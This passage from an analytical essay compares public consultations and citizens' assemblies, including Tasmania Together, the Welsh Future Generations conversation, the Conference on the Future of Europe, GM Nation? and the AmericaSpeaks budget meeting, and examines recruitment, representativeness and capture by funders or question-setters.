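For the first review, in 2005, the board sent a bus to 90 places in 80 days and held 35 forums. It reported that more than 10,000 people visited the bus. It also distributed over 100,000 questionnaires; 1,555 came back on paper and another 740 people replied electronically, a response rate of little more than 2%. This was about as low as the rate for the newspaper questionnaire in Alternatives for Washington. The second review, in 2010, drew over 5,000 responses, including 1,000 telephone interviews. In the speech *Tasmania Together Progress Board Repeal Bill 2012*, Armitage (2012), a member of the state's upper house, recalled seeing at the forums mostly people from local government and public agencies, who could make themselves heard whenever they liked.

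Armitage was explaining why she would vote to abolish the board. Lara Giddings, by then the Labor premier, had proposed this in October 2012. In *Tasmania Together Progress Board Repeal Bill 2012*, Giddings (2012) praised the board's work but argued that money was short, that national reporting schemes now did much of the same work and that the board's staff would be more useful in her department. Parliament agreed, and the board closed on 31 December 2012, eight years before the plan's target date.

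The financial argument for closing the board is weaker than it looks. Giddings put the saving at about $200,000 a year, which is tiny for a state government. Participedia's entry gives $1.1 million, and both figures may be right if the larger one is the board's full annual cost. A newspaper editor whom Armitage quoted wrote that the government had set aside $3.7 million to run the board until 2015, or more than $1 million a year. But Giddings planned to keep the staff and move them, so most of that cost would remain. The reporting, however, would no longer be independent. A unit in the premier's department would continue to track only those benchmarks that matched the government's priorities. The board's chairman warned that Tasmanians would no longer get a "spin-free" account of progress.

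It is unclear how much the plan achieved in its 11 years. Armitage had "yet to see many goals that have been achieved". Some indicators improved early on. Long-term unemployment fell from 6,900 people in 2001 to 3,600 in 2005, but jobs were plentiful all over Australia in those years, so the plan may have had nothing to do with it. The same newspaper editor complained that some benchmarks had changed to follow government policy, when the plan was supposed to guide policy. Still, Tasmania Together lasted through three changes of premier, more than most of the American programmes did. All four premiers belonged to the same party, so it is unknown whether the law would have protected the plan from an opponent.

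### The Wales We Want

The Welsh Government decided to pass a law on the interests of future generations before it asked the public what should be in it. In its *Future Generations Bill national conversations*, the minister responsible announced plans for a commissioner whose reports would draw on regular "national conversations". The minister asked Peter Davies, who already advised the government as Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, to run a pilot in spring 2014.

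Anyone could take part, by email, on social media, on postcards or at events in village halls. Cynnal Cymru ran the exercise with Davies. Its account, *The Wales We Want National Conversation*, reports that the exercise was launched on 18 February 2014 with the actor Michael Sheen. It also reports 20 events, 150 volunteer "Futures Champions" and 6,474 participants in the first year, about 0.2% of the Welsh population. Organisations also sent in their views, including the Welsh branch of EAUC, a network for sustainability in universities and colleges.

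The people involved believed that much of this reached the Act. EAUC's *Interim report launched for National Conversation* (2014) repeats the claim that the conversation had "informed and shaped" the goals in the Bill, and Cardiff University's *The future we want, within our limits* (2015) also credits it with helping to shape them. But *National Conversation helps to shape legislation* (Davies, 2014) describes the interim report as a summary of views on draft goals. The public was therefore commenting on a list that the government had already written, much as participants in the Dallas neighbourhood meetings probably were. Measuring the public's influence would require comparing that draft with the six goals in the Bill of July 2014 and checking whether the changes matched what participants had said.

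The later part of the conversation had limited opportunity to influence the Bill. Davies launched the final report at the beginning of March 2015, after the formal consultation had ended and when the Bill was close to the end of its passage. The Bill became law on 29 April. A seventh goal, "a globally responsible Wales", was added during the legislature's scrutiny. The other six are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier and more equal, and to have cohesive communities and a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language. The conversation most likely influenced the wording and emphasis of some of these goals and gave politicians evidence of public support, but it probably did not determine what the goals were about.

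The Welsh Act did more than Tasmania's to put its goals into practice. Public bodies, including the Welsh Government itself, must set objectives that contribute to the goals and take reasonable steps to meet those objectives. In each area, a public services board made up of local public bodies assesses well-being and writes a plan. The Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies, and the Auditor General examines whether they apply the principle of sustainable development. In April 2024, another law changed the wording of one goal, replacing "decent work" with "fair work" in the definition of a prosperous Wales, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2025).

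After ten years, these duties have changed procedures more clearly than results. Audit Wales' 2025 report *No time to lose* found good examples of public bodies working differently because of the Act, but also cases where they had given it little or no explicit thought. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, concluded that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He had recommended a review of the Act five years earlier and was disappointed by the response.

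A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, reviewed the Future Generations Act in 2025–26. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) reports that the committee found implementation had been too slow and public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first. The committee also thought the Act lacked the power to hold those bodies to account, and wanted the next government to reform it before the 2030 election. One witness, the former counsel general Mick Antoniw, worried about a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The committee also found that few people knew about the Act, although its supporters trace it back to a national conversation.

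Conditions in Wales also offer little evidence that the Act has worked. According to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, the Commissioner called cuts to preventive health spending "an act of collective self-sabotage" in a 2025 report. The Act directs public bodies to prevent problems, but years of austerity had left them short of money, and nobody knows how much deeper the cuts would have been without the Act.

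The duties still recur, however. After the 2026 election, a new government has to set its own well-being objectives, and ministers must publish a report on future trends within 12 months. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales also expects local authorities to review their plans in 2027 (*Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026). This can continue even if hardly anyone in these bodies remembers what 6,474 people said in 2014. The Commissioner has called for the public to take part again in deciding how to reform the Act.

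### The Conference on the Future of Europe

The EU's exercise was far larger and recruited its participants the most carefully of the four. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed it in 2019, hoping to revive European integration after Brexit. *Legal and Constitutional Reflections on the Conference on the Future of Europe* (Fabbrini, 2024) describes how it worked. In March 2021 the presidents of the European Parliament, the Council (where national governments are represented) and the European Commission signed a joint declaration that let participants discuss whatever mattered to them. The conference ran from 9 May 2021 to 9 May 2022.

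Four panels of 200 people, randomly selected to reflect the EU's population, each met three times, partly online. Each panel covered a large share of public policy. One, for example, dealt with the economy, social justice, jobs, education, culture, sport and digital technology. Member states could also hold their own panels, but only six did. France's effort was the largest, with 18 panels and more than 700 participants. A national conference reduced their 1,301 specific proposals to 14 priorities.

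Anyone could also post ideas on a multilingual website. AgenSIR's *Future of Europe Conference* reports 43,734 contributions. That is about one for every 10,000 of the union's nearly 450 million residents, and some people contributed more than once. By the final months, the war in Ukraine was also competing for public attention.

The panels made 178 recommendations, but a plenary of 449 members wrote the final list. Citizens held about a quarter of the plenary's seats, and the other members represented parliaments, governments, the Commission, regions, unions, employers and civic groups. The plenary combined the panels' recommendations with the national results and the online ideas into 49 proposals containing 326 measures. According to WiredGov's *Future of Europe* (2022), the representatives of the three EU institutions and the national parliaments expressed a consensus on the proposals,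 while the citizens stated their own positions. The final list may therefore include measures that no randomly selected panel asked for.

The plenary made specific proposals. It wanted health to become a responsibility that the EU shares with its members, and the EU to consider more common borrowing. It also proposed EU-wide referendums in exceptional cases. Its boldest proposal was to replace unanimous decisions by governments with qualified majority voting, in which a large enough majority can overrule the rest. The only exceptions would be admitting new members and changing the EU's fundamental principles. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Conference on the future of Europe* found that most of the measures extended what the EU was already doing or planning.

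The most important measures needed changes to the EU's treaties, which every member state has to ratify. Any one government could therefore block the proposal on voting, which asked governments to give up their veto over decisions. Macron and the Italian prime minister, Mario Draghi, supported treaty change in May 2022, and Germany, Italy, Spain and the Benelux countries declared themselves open to it. But on the conference's closing day 13 other governments, most of them northern or eastern European, published a statement opposing any premature move towards treaty change. They argued that it had never been the purpose of the conference.

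The European Parliament, by contrast, called in June 2022 for a convention to revise the treaties. National leaders did little more that month than call the conference a "unique opportunity" and ask the institutions for an effective follow-up. The Parliament proposed detailed amendments in November 2023, and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told it in July 2024 that she believed treaty change was necessary. In 2025, during Poland's presidency of the Council, governments were discussing reforms that would not change the treaties. Bion's *Work in EU Council on an internal reform of EU* described the Parliament's request for a convention as "dead in the water".

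The measures that needed no treaty change are harder to assess. The Commission formally replied in June 2022, according to European Business Review's *Commission sets out first analysis of the proposals* (2022). It divided its responses into existing policies that already addressed a proposal, laws it had already put forward, actions it was planning, and new initiatives. Only the new initiatives might have started with the conference, though it could also have altered some of the planned actions. Any overall rate of follow-up therefore depends on which groups one counts, as with the 80% reported for Alternatives for Washington.

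Independent observers have been unimpressed. In Table.Media's *One year after the Future Conference* (2023), Nicolai von Ondarza of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs saw "virtually no presentable results". At the end of 2024 Fabbrini still called the follow-up "underwhelming", although he shares the conference's diagnosis of the EU's weaknesses and thinks its proposals could guide a later reform. His support for the conference's ideas makes his description of the follow-up more credible but perhaps also harsher, since he wanted the treaties to change.

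One proposal the Commission could carry out by itself was to hold periodic citizens' assemblies. Since December 2022 it has run European Citizens' Panels, each with about 150 randomly selected people and a much narrower subject. The first dealt with food waste. In July 2023 the Commission proposed legally binding targets for reducing food waste and published the panel's recommendations with the proposal. The EU adopted binding targets in 2025. The Commission had already promised in 2020 to propose such targets, so the decision to act came before the panel, though the panel could still influence how the EU reduced food waste.

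### The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland

Scotland also chose citizens by lottery and asked them a very broad question, and again there was little follow-up. In March 2021 Scottish Government researchers asked the public about 14 of the assembly's recommendations, and all had majority support, from 56% for a central bank account for every citizen at birth to 82% for a living wage, so unpopularity was not the reason. (The researchers warned that many of these answers were first impressions.) But the government's reply contained little new policy, according to SPICe Spotlight's *Are citizens' assemblies in Scotland here to stay* (2021), a post by researchers at the Scottish Parliament. Even a £10 million fund for companies that wanted to try a four-day week was already in the government's programme. Three other recommendations, on tax powers and trade deals, were about matters the UK government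 controls. The assembly had cost £1.4 million, according to the Herald's Tom Gordon. The governing party had promised to hold citizens' assemblies every year, but budget constraints led the government to postpone or replace them, according to its *Open Government action plan 2021 to 2025*.

### What the lasting cases had in common

Careful recruitment does not explain which results lasted. The EU and Scotland selected people by lottery. Wales let anyone take part and reached a tiny share of its population, but only the Welsh goals are still in force. Choosing participants by lottery doesn't give anyone a reason to act on the result, though it may well make the result more legitimate.

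Having a law behind the goals helped but was not enough. Tasmania and Wales both had one, and an ordinary majority could repeal either. The main difference was who had duties under it. In Tasmania only the board did, so the government could close the board without disturbing any department's work. In Wales dozens of public bodies have to set objectives and write plans, and a commissioner and an auditor check on them. Repeal would disrupt all of this and invite accusations that the government no longer cared about future generations. The Welsh goals are also less specific. It is harder to show that Wales has failed to be "resilient" than it was for Armitage to complain about Tasmania's unmet goals. Welsh ministers set measurable indicators and milestones separately, so missing one does not discredit the goals. Tasmania's more specific plan was a more useful guide to policy, but being specific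 may also have made it more vulnerable.

It also mattered whether the people who received the results could act on them without others' agreement. Rudd could fund a bionic eye and the Commission could convene another panel, but an EU treaty needs the consent of 27 countries. The five cases are too few, and differ too much in size, wealth and party politics, to show how much each of these factors contributed.

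The clearest pattern is that the public's answers are much more likely to have an effect when officials ask about a law they are already preparing, as they did in the Welsh conversation and the EU's food waste panel. In Australia and Scotland, the government collected ideas first, then looked for policies that matched them and mostly found ones it already had. However, by the time officials are preparing a law, they have usually settled its purpose, and the public's part is to improve the wording or the measures. Asking earlier leaves more of the decision open, but the government is then less prepared to act on the answers.

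## Do the people who take part speak for the public?

Choosing participants carefully did little to make the results of past exercises last, but it matters because officials who receive a result want to know whether other citizens would have given the same answers. When anyone can join, officials can't judge this from the number of people who take part.

In 2003 the British government asked the public whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. Within a few months, people gave their views in open meetings and questionnaires, in small recruited groups and in a representative survey, which makes this an unusually good test of whether the people who take part speak for the public.

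### GM Nation?

By then Britain had been arguing about GM food for years, and campaigners had attacked crops in field trials. The government agreed to hold a public debate called *GM Nation?* alongside reviews of the science and the economics. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe how the debate worked. They were its official evaluators, though the organisers had no money to pay them.

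Between 3 June and 18 July 2003, some 20,000 people attended six national meetings, about 40 regional ones and more than 600 local ones, most of them organised by voluntary groups. The meetings were open to anyone, as was a questionnaire, on paper or online, with 13 statements to agree or disagree with. The organisers received 36,557 completed questionnaires. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the steering board, wanted to avoid the usual consultation, which he describes in the Open University's *GM* as "a sort of instruction and half-listen exercise".

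The organisers expected volunteers to be unusual, so they also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population into ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members read about GM crops and kept diaries in between. According to *Government by Elicitation* (Lezaun and Soneryd, 2006), the recruiters turned away anyone who had worked in biotechnology, journalism, advertising or a campaigning organisation in the previous five years, and anyone with a relative or close friend who had. Farmers could join only if they said they had a completely open mind.

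The evaluators then commissioned a survey from the polling firm MORI. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people at home between 19 July and 12 September. The survey used the attitude statements from the organisers' questionnaire, so most of the answers are comparable. The figures for the open questionnaire come from the official report, which the campaign site GMWatch reproduces in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003).

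| View | Open questionnaire | Representative survey |
|---|---|---|
| We know too little about long-term health effects | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| They could benefit consumers (open form: cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |
| They could benefit the environment (open form: fewer chemicals) | 14% | 44% |
| Confident that regulation is adequate (wording differed) | 7% | 19% |

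People who chose to return a form gave nearly the same answer as the survey sample about health risks but very different answers about benefits. In the survey, 56 people saw a possible benefit for developing countries for every 44 who did not. Among those who returned a form, 13 saw one for every 87 who did not. If self-selection alone caused the difference, people who saw no such benefit must have been about eight and a half times as likely to return a form as people who did. A difference that large is more plausible because fewer than one UK resident in a thousand returned a form. Some of the gap may also come from learning, since 19% of respondents said the debate had changed their minds at least a little.

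The large number of forms did not make the results representative of the public. A random sample of 36,557 people would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but these respondents had selected themselves, and their answer on developing countries differed from the survey's by 43 points. Adjusting for demographics would not have helped much either. Women made up 54% of respondents and 51% of the population, and fewer women than men were happy to eat GM food (5% against 12%). Correcting the balance would raise the overall share from 8% to about 8.4%. The South West of England supplied 22% of the forms with 8% of the population, but the organisers found no significant regional differences in the main clusters of attitudes. The respondents differed from the public mainly in how strongly they felt about GM crops.

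The small groups' views fell in between. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they also opposed growing GM crops commercially any time soon, but they wanted a delay, whereas just over half of the open respondents wanted no GM crops in the UK ever. Over the two weeks the groups became more worried about the risks and more convinced of the medical benefits. The official report treated them as a control group and argued that the wider public was not "a completely different audience" from the activists. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*, and the organisers later played down the claim. Campbell and Townsend had good reason to object, because even a random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the screening had removed many of the people with the closest connection to the subject.

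Campaigners distrusted the survey in turn. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* (2004) objected that other polls agreed with the official debate, and that one of the institutes involved in the evaluation was friendly to GM. The objection about polls has some merit. MORI had asked the survey's question, whether people supported or opposed GM food, in February and June 2003. Opposition was 56% in February, 46% in June and 36% in the survey after the debate. Support hardly moved from 14%, while the share who took neither side or did not know rose from 30% to 50%. So one representative survey doesn't settle what the public thinks, especially when many people have no firm opinion. Although the February figure is close to the 54% of open respondents who never wanted GM crops grown, nearly half of the February opponents only "tended" to oppose GM food, which is a much milder position.

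### Should the people who care most count for more?

Lezaun and Soneryd think the organisers of GM Nation? had their priorities backwards, because an exercise meant to widen participation most valued the views of people who did not participate. The ancient Greeks called someone who took no part in public affairs an *idiotes*, the origin of "idiot". One member of the steering board complained that people were using the meetings "as a platform to publicise their views", which is a normal use of a public meeting. On this view, those who care and know most should be heard, and a person who stays at home has not expressed a preference that anyone needs to count.

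The survey partly supports the argument about caring. In it, 17% strongly opposed GM food and only 3% strongly supported it, so opponents made up 85% of those with strong feelings. In the open questionnaire, 86% were unhappy about eating GM food. The questions differ and the close match is partly luck, but the open debate probably gave a fair picture of Britons with strong views. A government needs to know what these people think if it wants to predict whether planting will lead to boycotts and ruined crops.

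The argument about knowledge does worse. As Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) relates, the official report concluded that people's opposition hardened as they engaged with the subject. The small groups offer some support for this, though their members also came to see more benefits. But the open questionnaires do not fit it. The 28% of respondents who had attended a GM meeting before the debate gave much the same answers as the 69% who had not, and reading the official booklet made no difference either. If knowledge had produced the opposition, the better-informed respondents should have been noticeably more hostile. It is more likely that people who already opposed GM crops were keener to take part. (Almost everyone who fills in such a form has some interest in the subject, though, so these comparisons may miss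 the effect of learning on people who start with none.)

The 39% who neither supported nor opposed GM food had not consented to it. People outside the debate did have opinions, and one of the most common, that GM crops might help poorer countries, barely appeared in the open results. Some who stayed away did care about the issue. In the survey, 45% said they would like officials to consult them personally on GM policy, and 31% said they would not.

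Open participation is therefore a good way to collect objections and to find out how strongly opponents feel. It becomes misleading when someone presents percentages from the forms as the nation's views, as the BBC did with its headline "Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'". New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification instead gathered more than 10,000 open comments, held workshops and concluded that the country should proceed cautiously, according to *Experiences in Engaging the Public on Biotechnology Advances and Regulation*.

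Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, recommend adding a representative survey whenever organisers want to measure what the wider public thinks. A survey costs little compared with 600 meetings, and I can't see a good argument against it. But people answer surveys before they have thought much about the subject. Only 19% of MORI's respondents felt well informed about GM food. An assembly selected by lottery is supposed to be representative and also give its members time to think.

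### How a lottery fills 100 seats

Suppose an organiser wants an assembly of 100 people.

1. The organiser draws 30,000 addresses at random and sends each an invitation.
2. About 3% of the recipients accept, which gives 900 volunteers. They state their age, sex, education and place of residence.
3. The organiser sets quotas from the census. If 35% of adults have a degree, 35 seats go to graduates.
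4. A computer draws 100 of the 900 volunteers so that the group meets every quota at once.

Quotas make it impossible to give each volunteer the same chance of being selected. Graduates accept such invitations more often, so perhaps 600 of the 900 volunteers have a degree. These graduates compete for 35 seats, so each has a chance of about 6%, while the other 300 volunteers compete for 65 seats and have a chance of about 22% each. With several quotas, a badly designed procedure can leave some volunteers with almost no chance, because choosing people with their combination of traits would make the last few seats hard to fill.

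In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan and colleagues (2021) found a way to keep volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. For example, a panel of two might need one man and one woman, and one younger and one older person. The volunteers are a young woman (Ann), an older man (Bob), an older woman (Cath) and two young men (Dan and Ed). Only three pairs meet the quotas: Ann with Bob, Cath with Dan, and Cath with Ed.

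A simple procedure would pick one volunteer at random and then a suitable partner. Ann and Bob would each have a 40% chance of serving, Cath 60%, and Dan and Ed only 30% each. The algorithm instead draws among complete panels, giving each of the three possible pairs an equal chance. Ann, Bob, Dan and Ed then each have a 33% chance, and Cath has 67%. Cath's advantage is unavoidable because Dan and Ed can serve only with her, so reducing her chance would reduce theirs.

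For a real assembly, the algorithm first makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. There are far too many valid panels to list, so the software looks for panels that include the volunteers with the lowest chances, and stops when adding another panel would not raise those chances. It then draws one panel at random. Flanigan and colleagues tested this on data from ten real assemblies and found that volunteers' chances were substantially more equal than under the best earlier method. By the time they published, organisers had used their software to select more than 40 assemblies.

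The algorithm is fair only to the 900 people who said yes, and quotas for age or education won't correct for a difference in interest between them and the 29,100 who did not. If 10% of the public care strongly about the subject and accept at a rate of 12%, while everyone else accepts at 2%, the organiser gets 360 volunteers from the first group and 540 from the second. People who care strongly are then 40% of the volunteers, and they will fill about 40 of the 100 seats unless their interest is related to age or education. A table of the members' ages and degrees would not show this imbalance, which is a milder version of what happened with the GM questionnaires.

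An organiser could add a quota for interest or opinion, as the Scottish assembly's recruiters did for political attitudes. This requires a good survey of the public first, and volunteers who answer honestly. It also assumes that the few uninterested people who volunteer for several weekends of politics resemble the many who don't, which seems doubtful.

### Refusal, dropout and unequal speech

How many people refuse depends heavily on what organisers ask of them. At least half of those eligible usually agreed to join Hawaii's Televotes, which they could do from home. An invitation to give up several weekends will put off carers, shift workers and anyone who dislikes speaking in public. Paying members and providing childcare and transport can lower these barriers. These measures are less likely to persuade people who think the exercise is pointless. Rowe and colleagues found that participants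 in GM Nation? already suspected it would have little influence.

A carefully selected group can become unrepresentative if people drop out. Without repeated calls from staff, Televote's random sample would have ended up much like a group of volunteers. An assembly that meets over several months faces the same risk, so its organisers should report its make-up at both the first and last meetings.

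Members who stay may still not have an equal say. EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded project on citizens' assemblies, warns in a brief that the usual ways of speaking in these assemblies often silence minorities, according to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026). The project is testing remedies in three pilot assemblies. In Colchester, England, the affected communities helped shape the agenda from the start. Another pilot brings together people from across Europe who are deeply affected by insecure housing to deliberate among themselves.

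An experiment supports part of this warning. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, had groups of five discuss how to redistribute income, and varied the number of women and the voting rule. Under majority rule, women in the minority spoke for much less than their share of the time. The gap disappeared when the group had to decide unanimously, or when women were a large majority under majority rule. An assembly with equal numbers of men and women can easily end up with one woman and four men at a small table, so the seating plan and the voting rule can matter as much as the quotas.

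### How organised groups flood open channels

Anyone can reply through an open channel, and replying takes very little effort. An organisation with 50,000 members can therefore send them a ready-made text and produce more responses than the rest of the country. If the members are real and agree with the text, they are doing nothing wrong, but the total mostly measures how well they are organised.

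The GM Nation? organisers looked for signs of a campaign by reading a random sample of 200 written comments. Three contained the same list of ten questions for the government, and the organisers found no other sign of a campaign. If the sample was typical, about 1.5% of the responses contained copied text, too few to explain the results. But the check could not detect people who had joined in at a campaign's request and written their own answers. CropGen, a lobby group with funding from the biotechnology industry, also complained that anti-GM organisations had arranged and chaired many of the local meetings.

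A much worse case followed in the United States in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's 2021 report *Fake Comments* concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, so the totals for and against repeal could not show what Americans thought. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, most of them in the names of people who had not agreed to send them. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

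Investigators could spot many of these comments because they used the same wording. A chatbot can now word each one differently, so a search for identical text, like the one in 2003, would miss them. Organisers can ask for proof of identity, but this deters some genuine participants and does not prevent self-selection. A lottery is much harder to flood because an organisation cannot send itself more invitations, though it can still urge invited members to accept. If 1% of the population belonged to the organisation and half of its invited members accepted, they would make up about 14% of the volunteers.

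### People abroad and people not yet born

Everyone in the GM debate assumed that the public meant the people of the United Kingdom. It is less clear whom to invite to deliberate about AI, because a company in California can change how its chatbot answers people in Lagos and Jakarta, and its products also affect people who never use them. The 1,000 or so Americans who helped write rules for an Anthropic model could not speak for those people, however carefully they were chosen. OpenAI later surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a broader group that still left out most countries.

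A worldwide lottery would also raise problems. In a 100-member assembly that matched the world's population, India would have about 18 seats, China 17 and the United States four. At least 95 countries would have none. If each country had one seat, a citizen of Iceland would be thousands of times more likely to be chosen than a citizen of India. Few countries have a complete and accessible list of residents, and members would need interpreters for dozens of languages. The Conference on the Future of Europe drew its panels from 27 countries, but those countries already shared a parliament and a large interpreting service.

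People who are not yet born cannot take part, though decisions about AI may affect them for longer than anyone now alive. Others have to speak for them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales, or assembly members can try to imagine their interests. People are often willing to do this. In MORI's 2003 survey, 54% agreed that GM food posed risks to future generations, and only 10% disagreed. But these were the fears of adults in 2003, and their descendants might care more about cheap food or a stable climate.

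## Who controls the question, the evidence and the summary?

An assembly can match the population perfectly and still give the answer someone else wanted, because its members seldom choose the question or the evidence and often don't write the summary. An interested party can capture an exercise by paying for it, framing its question, picking its experts, guiding its discussions or writing up its results, and any one of these may be enough. In Goals for Dallas, business leaders chose the people who drafted the goals, and the goals did not address race.

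One of the loudest accusations of capture concerned "Our Budget, Our Economy", a meeting about the US national debt on 26 June 2010. AmericaSpeaks, a non-profit that ran large public meetings, linked 19 cities by video, and volunteers held 38 smaller events elsewhere. About 3,500 people took part. Researchers surveyed participants in the 19 cities before and after the discussion, so the accusation can be tested against evidence.

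### Who paid for the budget meeting?

A funder can restrict its grant to the topics it wants discussed, or hint that the next grant depends on the result. Organisers can protect themselves by finding several funders with different views, publishing what each one gave and keeping all of them out of the design.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Americans Come Together to Send Strong Message to Congress about Fiscal Future* (2010), a press release from the day of the meeting, lists MacArthur, the W.K. Kellogg Foundation and the Peter G. Peterson Foundation as funders. The critics objected to Peterson, a billionaire investment banker who had campaigned about government debt for decades. Five days before the meeting, the economist Dean Baker called it a "rigged deck". In *America Speaks Back* (2010), he wrote that Peterson was the main funder of AmericaSpeaks and wanted to gut Social Security, the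 public pension system, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

Levine (2010), who sat on the board of AmericaSpeaks, called the claim about funding "flatly false" and said that several foundations with a liberal reputation had given more to the meeting. The foundations' own records partly support him. The MacArthur Foundation's *Grantee Profile* shows $900,000 for the project, while a grant record from the Peterson Foundation shows $310,000. However, SourceWatch's *America Speaks*, an entry in a wiki critical of Peterson, cites a tax filing showing just over $4 million in total from Peterson between 2009 and 2011. The $310,000 may be one grant among several. The press release named the funders but not the amounts, which would have settled the argument.

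### Did the question decide the answer?

Whoever writes the question can make one problem look like the only problem. Participants at the budget meeting had to cut the projected 2025 federal deficit by $1.2 trillion, about half, using a list of 42 spending cuts and tax increases. *The Difference that Deliberation Makes* (Esterling, Fung and colleagues, 2010), an outside evaluation, acknowledges that this frame was narrow from some points of view, since none of the options allowed a higher deficit.

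Political scientists Benjamin Page and Lawrence Jacobs warned that a day spent on the "challenge" of the deficit could distract participants from other concerns and lead them to say they would tolerate pension cuts that they would strongly oppose at home or at work (quoted in Sides, 2010, *The “America Speaks” Forums and Public Opinion about Social Security*). Baker went further and predicted that the framing "virtually guarantees" majorities for big cuts to Social Security and Medicare.

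The best safeguard is to let participants reject or change the question. AmericaSpeaks partly did this. People could suggest their own options, and tables did not have to reach the target, which only 163 of the 350 did. The options for public health insurance were to cut spending by 5%, 10% or 15% or to change nothing, and many participants disliked all of them. The campaigner Roger Hickey, quoted by SourceWatch, says people demanded a vote on "single-payer" insurance, in which the government covers everyone, and several rooms cheered when the organisers announced a way to write it in.

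A write-in still provides weaker evidence of support than a printed option. Everyone voted on the 5% cut, so its support can be given as a percentage, whereas the organisers' report says only that "many" tables supported reforms such as single-payer.

### Experts and facilitators

An interested party that chooses the experts can leave out inconvenient facts without stating anything false. AmericaSpeaks had an advisory committee of about 30 people vet its materials. The members came from organisations ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute. Kevin Esterling, one of the evaluators, wrote in the political science blog Good Authority that he could not think of anything more the organisers could have done to be neutral.

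The critics still found gaps in the briefing book. Baker complained that it never mentioned that the average hourly wage would buy about 20% more in 2025, which might make a small tax increase look more bearable. Page objected to its statement that employees pay a 6.2% payroll tax for Social Security. In an email reproduced in *Final Thoughts on the America Speaks Forums* (Sides, 2010), he argued that the real burden is double, because the employer's share comes out of wages too.

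A committee that balances left and right can ensure that both sides of a familiar argument appear, but it's less likely to notice what all its members overlook. Baker pointed out that nobody connected with the project had warned of the housing bubble, whose collapse had just added greatly to the debt. An organiser could reduce this problem by letting outside critics write whatever they like in a few pages of the briefing book.

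Fort Collins, Colorado, let residents choose the evidence instead. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, describes an assembly of 20 people, chosen by lottery, that considered what to do with the site of a demolished stadium. (Lukensmeyer founded AmericaSpeaks and led the 2010 meeting.) A separate committee of 12 residents decided which background materials the assembly should receive. This takes the choice away from the sponsor, though residents may not know what an expert has left out. As a check on the whole process, the city's voters later voted on the assembly's plan and a rival one. People could vote for both, and the assembly's plan won 67% support and the rival 45%.

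Facilitators have a different kind of influence, because they can call on people they agree with, cut off an objection or press a hesitant group towards consensus. At the budget meeting, the organisers seated people at random and gave every table a volunteer facilitator. 24 field researchers observed the meeting. In the evaluators' survey, 96% of participants found the facilitators helpful at staying neutral, and 73% called the whole meeting fair and unbiased, while 19% disagreed.

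These ratings are good evidence about the facilitators, whom participants could watch all day, but much weaker evidence about the briefing book. Participants were unlikely to notice if it left out a fact they had never heard. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), where Baker worked, questioned 74 people as they left. According to CEPR's *Poll Finds AmericaSpeaks Participants Poorly Informed About the Deficit and Economy* (2010), the vast majority had no idea how large the deficit had been just before the recession. The sample was tiny and the pollster was hostile, but the poll asked what participants knew, which a satisfaction survey would not measure.

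Critics of an exercise may also try to influence it. Levine reported that the progressive campaign group MoveOn had apparently urged its members to get into the meeting, or to protest outside if they could not. The field researchers noticed that some participants had handouts and fliers and seemed to belong to a group with a specific goal.

### The summary and a software error

Most officials read only the summary, so its author can change what they believe participants voted for. On the day of the meeting, the MacArthur press release listed raising the age for a full Social Security pension to 69 among the reforms that participants "preferred". Three days later, Public News Service's *Granite Staters Have Spoken* (2010) reported that a majority supported this change.

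There was no such majority. On questions that allowed several choices, the voting software had sometimes counted a person twice if they pressed a button more than once. The organisers published corrected figures in *Finding Common Ground on Our Fiscal Future* (2010), their interim report to Congress of 27 July. The first figures below come from a HuffPost article (2010) by an analyst at the Economic Policy Institute, and from a Wall Street Journal column that SourceWatch quotes.

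| Option | First figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the Social Security tax to more of high earners' pay | 85% | 60% |
| Extra 5% tax on incomes above $1 million | 68% | 54% |
| Carbon tax | 64% | 54% |
| Tax on securities transactions | 61% | 50% |
| Raise the top corporate tax rate to 40% | 59% | 44% |
| Full pension at 69 | 52% | 39% |
| Personal savings accounts within Social Security | 27% | 17% |

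The error was probably innocent, since it inflated support for tax increases as much as for pension cuts. But Carolyn Lukensmeyer was due to present the findings to President Obama's deficit commission on 30 June, and HuffPost did not report the coming correction until 15 July. The organisers' report then played down the change by saying that the order of the top preferences had essentially stayed the same. This is true, but the politically sensitive claim, that a majority of ordinary Americans would accept a later pension, was wrong.

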